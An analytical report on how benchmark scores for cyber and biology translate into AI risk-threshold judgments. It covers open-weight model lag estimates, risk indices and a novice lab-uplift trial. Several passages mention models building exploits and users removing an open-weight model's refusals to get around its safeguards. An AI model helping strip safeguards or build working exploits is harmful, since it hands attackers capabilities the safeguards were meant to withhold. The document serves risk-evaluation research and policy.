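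Someone who wants to rule out a danger should pay more attention to that one success than to the average, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, seven attempts would give about a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷). The 10% figure is very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Repeated attempts would be riskier for the attacker against a real company than in the cyber range, because each failure could alert the defenders.

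CAISI also places models on a single scale of cyber ability, using a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of models together. A lead of *d* points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by

10^(*d*/400)

so 400 points correspond to ten times the odds. The size of K3's gap on this scale can be roughly estimated by treating the ExploitBench scores as success rates. K3's odds are then 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, and the American models' odds are 0.76/0.24, or 3.2. The ratio is nearly seven, which gives a gap of about 330 points. The same calculation puts K3 only about 70 points ahead of GLM-5.2. CAISI's own estimate for K3 has a wider margin of error than those for the other models because it depends on ExploitBench alone. K3's hosting arrangements had limited which tests the institutes could run.

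The security company Irregular reached a similar view with different tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 did well on short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model the company had tested to complete one of its multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on those scenarios. On the hardest set, which involves open-ended research on real targets, K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

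### Whether a knowledge test would have shown the gap

AISI and CAISI reported no knowledge test for K3, but CAISI had compared an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, Kimi scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%, a gap that nobody could have predicted from the exam results alone.

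WMDP-Cyber might have separated the two models somewhat better than MMLU-Pro, which is not about security, but it would probably still have missed most of K3's deficit in July. Irregular found that K3 was closer to the best closed models in basic security knowledge than in staying reliable over a long operation and turning partial progress into a verified result. Four-option questions don't require those last two abilities, and K3's strong results on written chemistry and virology questions don't show whether it has them either.

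The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, may explain why K3 lagged so far behind in building exploits. The joint assessment did not investigate the cause.

Tests that seem much closer to hacking can also mislead. In August 2026, Z.ai published results for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just ahead of 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes CyberGym as a test of how well models find known vulnerabilities, and names the Anthropic model as Fable 5. GLM-5.3 was much further behind on two other tests, so an evaluator who used only CyberGym would have judged the two models about equal. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and the Anthropic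 model 78.0%. In a third, six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and the Anthropic model 247.

General coding scores are an even worse guide. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical command-line tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold in cyber, according to OpenAI, but K3.1 Pro's higher coding score doesn't show that K3.1 Pro had reached it too.

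### How many months behind

Several groups express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They look for the earliest closed model that performed about as well as the open one and subtract the release dates:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed model with similar results

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. The two figures come from different tests. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, which AISI sorts into four levels, from those for a technically minded beginner to those for someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

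The higher figure comes from the ranges. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, a little under seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers this the weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The cause hardly matters to an attacker, but a developer could perhaps fix the second problem without teaching the model anything about security.

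The best open-weight model was four to seven months behind, and others were further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in cyber. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

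The research group Epoch AI published its own estimate in October, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Barry used a cyber version of Epoch's general index of AI ability, which combines many tests into one number. GLM-5.3, by then the top open-weight model, matched the scores the closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* shows that the cyber index draws on about fifteen tests, most of which involve building exploits.

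The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference between these estimates. Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months in general AI ability, or eight points on its index, which makes open-weight models look weaker in cyber than elsewhere. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the opposite for that model. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in overall ability, where it matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025), and about four months behind in cyber, where it matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026). An index that consists mostly of exploit-building tests will show a longer lag for models like GLM-5.3, which are better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

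All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. The argument is about AI in general, and nobody has shown that it applies equally to cyber. AISI also uses its own tasks, and a developer would find it harder to prepare a model for those than for a public test.

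The most recent estimate concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training, which Moonshot introduced in October. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data while keeping the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

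In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger security measures than the earlier ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The lag was therefore about four months between the two models' releases, or five if measured to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights in November. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more capable.

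Moonshot kept to its stated aim, since K3.1 Pro matched but did not exceed an existing level. But removing the cyber material from training did not keep the model weak at cyberattack. It may have made the model weaker than it would otherwise have been, but checking this would require comparing it with a version trained on that material. In July, K3 was well below the leading American models, and about three months later its successor matched a model that had led the field in June.

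### From a lag to a threshold

A lag in months shows how a model compares with other models, not whether it has crossed a danger threshold. A model six months behind the leaders may be dangerous or harmless, depending on how dangerous the leaders were six months ago. The same lag can also mean different gaps in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever recorded. A model four months behind in March was close to the leaders in ability, but one four months behind in July could still be at the level the leaders had reached before those jumps.

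The usual defense of lag estimates is that they compare a model with an earlier one whose developer did publish a risk finding. GLM-5.2 is a fair test of this. On AISI's short tasks, it matched GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in cyber as a precaution. An outsider could reasonably infer that GLM-5.2 might also belong at the High level, although Z.ai had published no such finding.

The ranges weaken that inference. OpenAI's example of High ability was a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target, whereas GLM-5.2 stalled, on average, about a third of the way through a network with no defenders. There are fewer ranges than short tasks, but they are much closer to the threshold's wording, so GLM-5.2's match with GPT-5.3-Codex is only a reason for caution. Even K3's one complete run falls short of OpenAI's example, because that network was weakly defended.

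The reply has a further weakness in cyber. Many of the models that AISI and CAISI use for comparison, including Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, come from Anthropic, whose policy has no formal cyber threshold. Matching Mythos 5 is good evidence of K3.1 Pro's ability, but Mythos 5 has no formal cyber risk determination that could be applied to K3.1 Pro. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first because of the risk.

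*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), likens GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a free rival, but other evidence supports the claim about exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This result is more direct evidence about a threshold than any number of months, because the model did part of what the threshold describes, to software that people use.

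A lag is more useful as a warning of what is coming. OpenAI released Astra, its Critical-level model, in early September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them will match Astra's cyber ability between January and April 2027, and its developer may publish no risk finding. AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that the leading models had made that spring. By October, K3.1 Pro had caught up with a model released after those jumps.

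## How a test score becomes a verdict

A test score compares a model with human experts or other models, while a threshold determination is a claim about whether the model would give a certain kind of person meaningful help in causing harm. Outsiders need extra premises to infer the second from the first, and they often leave those premises unstated.

Outsiders commonly draw four inferences from test scores. They may treat a low score as evidence that a model is below a threshold, or a score above the expert baseline as evidence that it is over one. They may also compare the model with a reference model, one whose developer has published a determination, and assume that models with equal scores should receive the same determination. Finally, some organisations combine many scores into one index and infer a level of risk from it.

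A safety framework with numerical thresholds still requires judgement. xAI's framework has such thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found in the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index that the company had not specified how crossing one would lead to safeguards.

### Ruling danger out

Rule-out means using a low score to conclude that a model is below a threshold. The argument has four premises:

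- A model can't give the help that the threshold describes without a certain ability.
- The test measures that ability.
- The evaluator got the model to perform about as well as an attacker could.
- The model scored too low to have the ability.

The first premise holds best for easy tests. A model that can't explain why a routine experiment failed is unlikely to help a novice fix one. The premise is much less convincing for very hard tests such as Cybench, because a model can fail them and still be useful to an ordinary criminal.

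The third premise is the weakest, especially for outsiders. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. An evaluator who counted refusals as wrong answers would have scored Opus 4 below 10% and might have concluded that it knew almost nothing. An open-weight model's score would also have to stay low after other people retrained the model and gave it better tools, which nobody can check on the day of release.

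### Ruling danger in

Rule-in means using a high score to conclude that a model is above a threshold. In biology, a high score is usually one that beats the expert baseline. The reasoning is that the model gives better answers than specialists, so a novice who uses it has something like a specialist to ask. If novices fail because they lack a specialist, the model gives them the meaningful help that the threshold describes.

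Most of the doubt is about whether expert advice is what novices lack. They may also lack manual skill, materials, time or the ability to recognise a good answer, and a written test measures none of these. In *2025 in Review* (2026), Mueller and Donoughe describe SecureBio's attempt to address this problem by moving beyond tests of whether a model knows biology, towards tests of whether it "meaningfully" expands harmful capabilities.

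Comparison with experts also no longer separates the leading models from one another. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* tracked 27 models over three years and found that the best had overtaken experts on several of the hardest public tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models also outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. If beating experts were enough to rule a model in, outsiders would have had to place nearly every leading model of the past two years above the threshold.

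Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both beat every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), yet OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in biology and Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the first threshold. Both companies may be right, since they word their thresholds differently and considered evidence besides the VCT. But an outsider who knew only that a model had beaten every expert could not have predicted either finding.

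### Why a pass and a fail carry different weight

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of models over a threshold pass a cut-off on a test, but so do 60% of models under the threshold. Before testing a new model, an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that it is over the threshold.

Imagine 1,000 such models. Of the 300 over the threshold, 285 pass. Of the 700 under it, 420 pass. That makes 705 passes, and the probability that a model that passed is over the threshold is

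285 / 705 ≈ 40%

The other 295 models fail, and only 15 of them are over the threshold:

15 / 295 ≈ 5%

A pass raises the evaluator's estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 30% to about 40%, while a fail lowers it to about 5%. The test is therefore useful for ruling out danger, but a pass does very little to confirm it because the cut-off is low enough for most harmless models to reach.

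A harder cut-off reverses the pattern. If only 50% of models over the threshold and 5% of those under it could pass, a pass would raise the probability to 81%, but a fail would still leave it at 18%. An evaluator who wants to draw both kinds of conclusion generally needs two cut-offs, and a score between them is weak evidence either way.

Refusals can make a fail much weaker evidence that a model is harmless. In the original example, suppose that some dangerous models refuse so many questions that only 70% of the dangerous models pass. Then 90 dangerous models fail along with 280 harmless ones, so a model that fails has a 24% chance of being dangerous instead of 5%, even though the test and the cut-off are the same.

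A second test helps less than one might expect. Passing two independent tests of the original kind would raise the probability from 30% to about 52%, but the true figure would be lower because real tests are rarely independent. A model that is good at one written biology test tends to be good at the next.

The example also needs numbers that nobody has. To learn what share of models over a threshold pass a test, an evaluator would need trustworthy determinations for many models, and only a few companies publish such determinations. The 30% starting figure is also a judgement. The arithmetic is still worth doing with rough guesses, because the evaluator then has to consider how many harmless models would have got the same score.

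### Reasoning from a reference model

Comparing a model with a reference model avoids the need to decide what score counts as dangerous. If an undocumented model scores the same as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, perhaps the undocumented model belongs at High too. This assumes that the two models took the same test under the same conditions, that OpenAI's rating was sound, and that models with equal scores are also equal in everything else OpenAI considered. The last assumption is the hardest to defend, since OpenAI didn't rely on public test scores alone.

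Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) likened Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with tools. But CAISI and AISI matched it to several older models, depending on the test. An outsider could therefore choose among several reference models and unintentionally pick the one whose risk determination suited their argument.

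Safeguards also complicate the comparison. Meta rated Muse Spark "High" before safeguards and lower with them. If an open-weight model matches Muse Spark's ability, the "High" rating is the one to apply to it.

Developers make a related argument when they compare a new model with those already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI released its gpt-oss models after concluding that they were not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. Since some of those existing models had no published risk findings, the comparison could show that gpt-oss added little to the existing danger, but not that this danger was low.

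Transformer calls this standard a "moving target". Each release can be slightly more capable than the last and still pass the comparison, so after ten releases the newest model may be far more capable than the first. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations.

A test score that matches the score of a model above a risk threshold is still a good reason for caution. If the match is misleading, the usual result is some unnecessary protection. Inferring that a model is safe because its score matches that of a model a developer cleared is riskier for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them if the inference is wrong.

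### From an index to a risk band

A composite index combines results from many tests into one number, and its designers or readers then divide the scale into bands such as "low" and "high". The bands are meaningful only if the tests measure abilities that matter for harm, the weights reflect how much each ability matters, and the lines between bands fall where the danger changes. The placement of those lines is usually the weakest part, because designers can check whether an index predicts scores on other tests but have almost no cases of real harm from which to judge where "high" should begin.

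Without a well-supported threshold between safe and dangerous scores, an index gives only a ranking, and people readily treat rankings as verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.5 got the lowest score on one risk index, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* called it the "current safest frontier model." It may have been the safest of the models compared, but a model can have the lowest score in its group and still be dangerous.

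A weighted average can also hide a serious risk. A model that is exceptionally good at one hazardous task and poor at five others may have an unremarkable average, even though an attacker might need help with only that one. Three public systems handle these problems differently.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025. It tracks risks from cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of human control over AI systems. It covers models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek and others that publish little about risk.

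In each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score. The capability scores use public tests such as WMDP, LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench and Cybench. The safety scores come largely from tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, including SOSBench, and of how well they withstand attempts to get round their safeguards. Concordia then calculates a risk index, which is higher for models with more capability and lower for models with more safety. A simple index of this type, given here only to illustrate the idea, would be

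risk = capability × (1 − safety/100)

with both scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Concordia's own weighting may differ.

Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index of any model had risen by 31% in cyber, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Models that reason before answering were much more capable than other models but hardly any safer. Only 15% of models refused more than four-fifths of SOSBench's harmful biology requests, and 35% refused fewer than one-fifth.

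The risk indices of DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models rose and then fell in cyber, biology and chemistry, and those of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas, even though the most capable models overall were mostly closed ones. A very capable model with strong safeguards can therefore have a low index, so a low index can't replace a determination like OpenAI's, which starts from what the model can do when it rarely refuses.

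Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* summarized the report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, as showing that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. On 12 August, it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

That rise is comparable with the increases of 17% to 50% in the first report only if version 2.0 calculates the index the same way, because a change of tests or weights can shift every model's score. Crossing a threshold on Concordia's platform is also different from crossing one in a developer's framework, because each organisation sets its own thresholds.

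### Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, reaches something closer to a verdict. In the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, it sorted 18 models into zones that determine what a developer should do:

| Zone | What puts a model there | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Green | It has crossed neither line | Routine release with continuous monitoring |
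| Yellow | It has crossed a yellow line, an early warning tied to a concrete threat scenario | Stronger safeguards and controlled release |
| Red | It has crossed a red line, which marks an intolerable outcome | Suspension of development or release until the risk falls |

The Laboratory draws the lines by considering where a model would operate, who might misuse it and what ability they would need. This method comes from a framework that the Laboratory wrote with Concordia, so the two Chinese systems are not fully independent checks on each other. The method is more informative than a ranking because it ties each warning to a scenario, but it also requires more judgement because somebody has to decide whether a score makes the scenario realistic.

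No model reached the red zone, and all of them stayed in the green zone for cyber. In biology and chemistry, the Laboratory was "unable to rule out" that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and added that it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to say more. A reader who reports that "most models are yellow" mistakes this failure to rule out the yellow zone for a finding that the models belong there.

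On a six-point scale, the Laboratory scored the troubleshooting of biological protocols at two, the same as each of its two cyber tests, and hazardous biological knowledge at three. The concern in biology therefore came more from knowledge than from troubleshooting, although troubleshooting is closer to the help a novice would need. When assessing knowledge, the Laboratory also considered whether models refused improper requests.

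The sample included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral models, so outsiders got at least a tentative risk finding on developers that had published none. But the Laboratory tested no models released after 10 July 2025, and later models are far more capable.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February 2026, covers 13 models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and MiniMax's M2.1, which were not in the 2025 sample. It tests for cyberattack, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but has no new results for biology or chemistry, so neither version gives the Laboratory's view of Kimi K2's biological risk. The update's summary also no longer assigns a zone to each test.

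### SecureBio's index

The Bio Capabilities Index on SecureBio's public dashboard combines results from over a dozen measures into an estimate of a model's biological ability, but it does not assign a risk band. SecureBio calculates the index with the same method Epoch AI uses for its general index.

The method deals with a practical problem. Models rarely take all the same tests, so comparing their average scores would favour those that took the easy ones. It therefore estimates two things together: the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test. The expected score depends on the gap between them:

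expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*)))

*A* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of *A*, *D* and *s* that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the actual scores.

Suppose that *s* is 1 for two tests, an easy one with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 2. Model X takes only the easy test and scores 73%, which corresponds to an ability of 1. Model Y takes only the hard test and scores 50%, which corresponds to an ability of 2. Y is the stronger model despite its lower score, and would be expected to score about 88% on the easy test. The method can determine which test is harder only if some models have taken both.

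The scale has no natural zero, because adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so its designers have to choose one. CAISI's cyber scale has the same property. An index of 150 is meaningful only when compared with another model's index, so this method can't produce a threshold by itself.

The index can, however, make reasoning from a reference model safer, because an outsider who uses it to compare two models relies on many tests instead of one. A human baseline could go on the same scale, but that would again raise the question of what follows when a model beats experts. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists understanding AI that exceeds all human experts among the field's most pressing challenges.

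The formula also simplifies by giving each model a single ability. GPT-5.5 set a record on VCT but scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of very rare knowledge. The older GPT-5.2 Pro refused about a sixth of that test's questions but scored 63.2% on the rest. A single number can't capture a reversal like this, which might matter a great deal to an attacker who needed rare knowledge.

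### When refusals lower the risk index

One objection to indexes like Concordia's is that they mix what a model can do with what it will do. This matters most for open-weight models, whose built-in safeguards users can bypass, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out.

The simple formula given earlier shows how large the effect could be. These scores are invented:

| Model | Capability | Safety | Risk index |
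|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model with strong safeguards | 80 | 90 | 8 |
| Open-weight model as released | 60 | 90 | 6 |
| The same open-weight model after somebody removes its refusals | 60 | 0 | 60 |

As released, the open-weight model looks like the safer of the two. Any skilled user could make a change that raises its index tenfold without adding new knowledge. A novice might not know how to make the change, but one skilled person could make it and share the modified model with everyone.

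One argument for including safety scores is that people who use a closed model through the developer's service face its safeguards, so an index that ignored them would exaggerate the risk from that service. Concordia also publishes the capability and safety scores separately and identifies the models for which no rival is both more capable and less safe. Readers can therefore set the safety score aside when they assess an open-weight model. This works well for careful readers but doesn't help those who look only at the ranking.

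SecureBio distinguishes the two questions more clearly. Its dashboard reports safeguards through separate measures such as BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts, some of which a model should refuse and others it should answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* finds that a few highly capable closed models have the strongest safeguards, but warns that these offer little practical security if attackers can use capable, permissive open-weight models instead.

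Refusals can still lower a capability score. In its work on GPT-5.5, SecureBio corrected for this by also calculating scores on only the questions that a model answered. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the rest right, then

raw score = (1 − *r*) × *a*

and dividing by (1 − *r*) recovers *a*. With few refusals, the correction is reliable. When a model refuses most of a test, the remaining questions may be unusually easy or harmless, and *a* may say little about the others. It would be better to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. For an open-weight model, an outsider can make one without the developer's permission.

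The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the best closed models in capability but far behind them in safety. The capability result is a much better guide than the safety result to what a determined attacker could get from the model.

### When the index follows general ability

The other objection is that these risk indexes mostly measure a model's general capability. A more capable model reads more carefully, reasons for longer and makes fewer mistakes, so it does better on almost any test, including tests of hazardous skills. If that is all a risk index measures, its designers could use a general index instead.

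Some evidence supports the objection. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports a strong correlation between models' general reasoning and their success on Cybench puzzles. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai of SecureBio shows scores rising on all the biology tests that SecureBio follows, including tests that other groups wrote. A common underlying ability would produce this pattern, although developers may also have been adding more biology to the training data.

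General ability explains only part of the difference in scores. Kimi K2 Thinking nearly tied with GPT-5 on an academic exam but fell far behind it on Cybench. Concordia found that the top WMDP-Cyber score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year, while WMDP chemistry scores rose only slightly and varied little between models. Concordia's comparison is weaker evidence than the Kimi comparison because general ability affects some test scores more than others.

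The designers can also reply that a correlation with general ability doesn't make an index wrong. If general reasoning makes a model useful to an attacker, a risk index ought to rise with it. The objection is more damaging to claims about a single area. Before calling a model unusually dangerous in biology, an evaluator should check whether its biology score is higher than its general ability would predict. A developer that had removed hazardous material from the training data would hope for a score lower than predicted.

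General progress can also weaken a score as evidence. In the invented example, 60% of models under the threshold passed the test. If progress raised that share to 90%, while the pass rate for dangerous models stayed at 95%, a pass would raise the evaluator's estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous from 30% to only 31%, and a fail would lower it to 18% instead of 5%.

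## Whether scores track the help an attacker would get

A high score on a biology test is a warning sign only if people who use high-scoring models get further towards a weapon than people who don't. Researchers argued about this for years with very little laboratory evidence. In 2026, a large trial reported that models which had outscored virologists gave beginners little measurable help. A later study of the participants' records suggests that this was partly because the models gave bad advice, and that newer models give better advice.

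### The stages of an attack

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a biological attack as a chain. An attacker forms a harmful intention, has a biological idea, turns it into data such as a genome, makes a living organism from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it. The attacker also needs materials and a place to work. If any link fails, the attack fails.

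| Stage | What the public biology tests cover |
|---|---|
| Intent | Nothing |
| Planning | Background knowledge, mainly through WMDP |
| Acquisition | Very little |
| Laboratory work | Written advice on procedures and failed experiments, through LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench and VCT |
| Release | Very little |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* likewise places WMDP's biology questions mainly at the stages of forming an idea and designing a biological agent. The troubleshooting tests cover the laboratory stage, but only the part that can be described in a written answer.

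The gaps matter because the stages multiply. For someone who has already decided to attack, and if the stages are independent,

P(success) = P(plan) × P(acquire) × P(lab work) × P(release)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these chances are 40%, 10%, 5% and 20%. The attacker then succeeds about once in 2,500 attempts. Perfect help with planning would raise the overall chance only two and a half times, because planning already succeeds 40% of the time. Perfect help with laboratory work, which succeeds 5% of the time, could in principle raise it twentyfold. Real stages aren't independent, since a better plan can make the laboratory work easier, but a test that mostly covers planning may still measure the kind of help that matters least.

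*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) maps tests onto the stages of an attack. It finds in the published evidence that models' help with ideas is large and close to its ceiling, and that their help with design is substantial. Their measured help over the whole chain of stages is low and uncertain, and doesn't rise steadily from one generation of models to the next.

### Ho and Berg's analysis

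In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined whether the tests behind such decisions were good evidence, using what eight developers had published about their biological evaluations.

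Of the three public tests developers used most, Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP, because it tests tacit knowledge that matters for work with animal viruses. LAB-Bench relies on published information about general biology. Its ProtocolQA questions contain artificial errors that may not resemble the mistakes people make, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP's questions often reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz.

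Ho and Berg considered two objections from people who doubt that chatbots add much danger. The first is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which people learn by doing. Written questions can't test this skill, and neither can trials in which participants only write plans, such as Anthropic's trial on acquiring a weapon. Ho and Berg thought the objection had some force but was overstated, because virologists did not seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge can also be put into words, so a model that does well on VCT should still worry someone who regards tacit knowledge as the main barrier.

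The other objection is that making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. The evaluations barely covered this obstacle. But many people already have access to such laboratories, and Ho and Berg note that some attacks may not need one.

They concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to develop a biological weapon. The evaluations did not rule this out either, because most models by then scored too well. They therefore thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. They suggested studies in real laboratories, perhaps every six months, but warned that these could also mislead. A trial might overstate a model's help because it supplies the equipment, or understate it because it ends long before a determined attacker would give up.

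### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran such a study in the summer of 2025. The study, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. For eight weeks, they worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a low-risk one that cannot replicate by itself.

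The researchers assigned participants at random. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the filters on dangerous biology switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use a chatbot. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

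Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on VCT and two parts of LAB-Bench, so the trial also tested whether high scores on those tests lead to practical help.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
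| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Five people managed it with the internet alone and four with models, which gives a ratio of

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

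The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than 2.5.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. Given that rate, they calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. Even if models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

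The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly expand what beginners could do, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

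Other results also suggested modest help. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models completed the cell task, compared with 63% of the others. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although it is one of many comparisons.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think that the models helped less than they had expected, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys some skills better than text does, and that a beginner may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. But people who used the models more did no better at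 growing cells, so low use alone can't explain the low success rate.

The trial also left out two stages of a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain a laboratory and materials, because Active Site supplied them, or join their separate tasks into one process.

### Where the plans went wrong

The DNA task strongly affected the main result. About 14 people with models produced the virus, and so did nine people without them. But only four of the 14 had also completed the DNA task, compared with five of the nine. DNA assembly was the only task on which the group with models did worse.

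In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND published an explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right materials from a list and a method for combining them. This took no manual skill, so a model should have been able to help.

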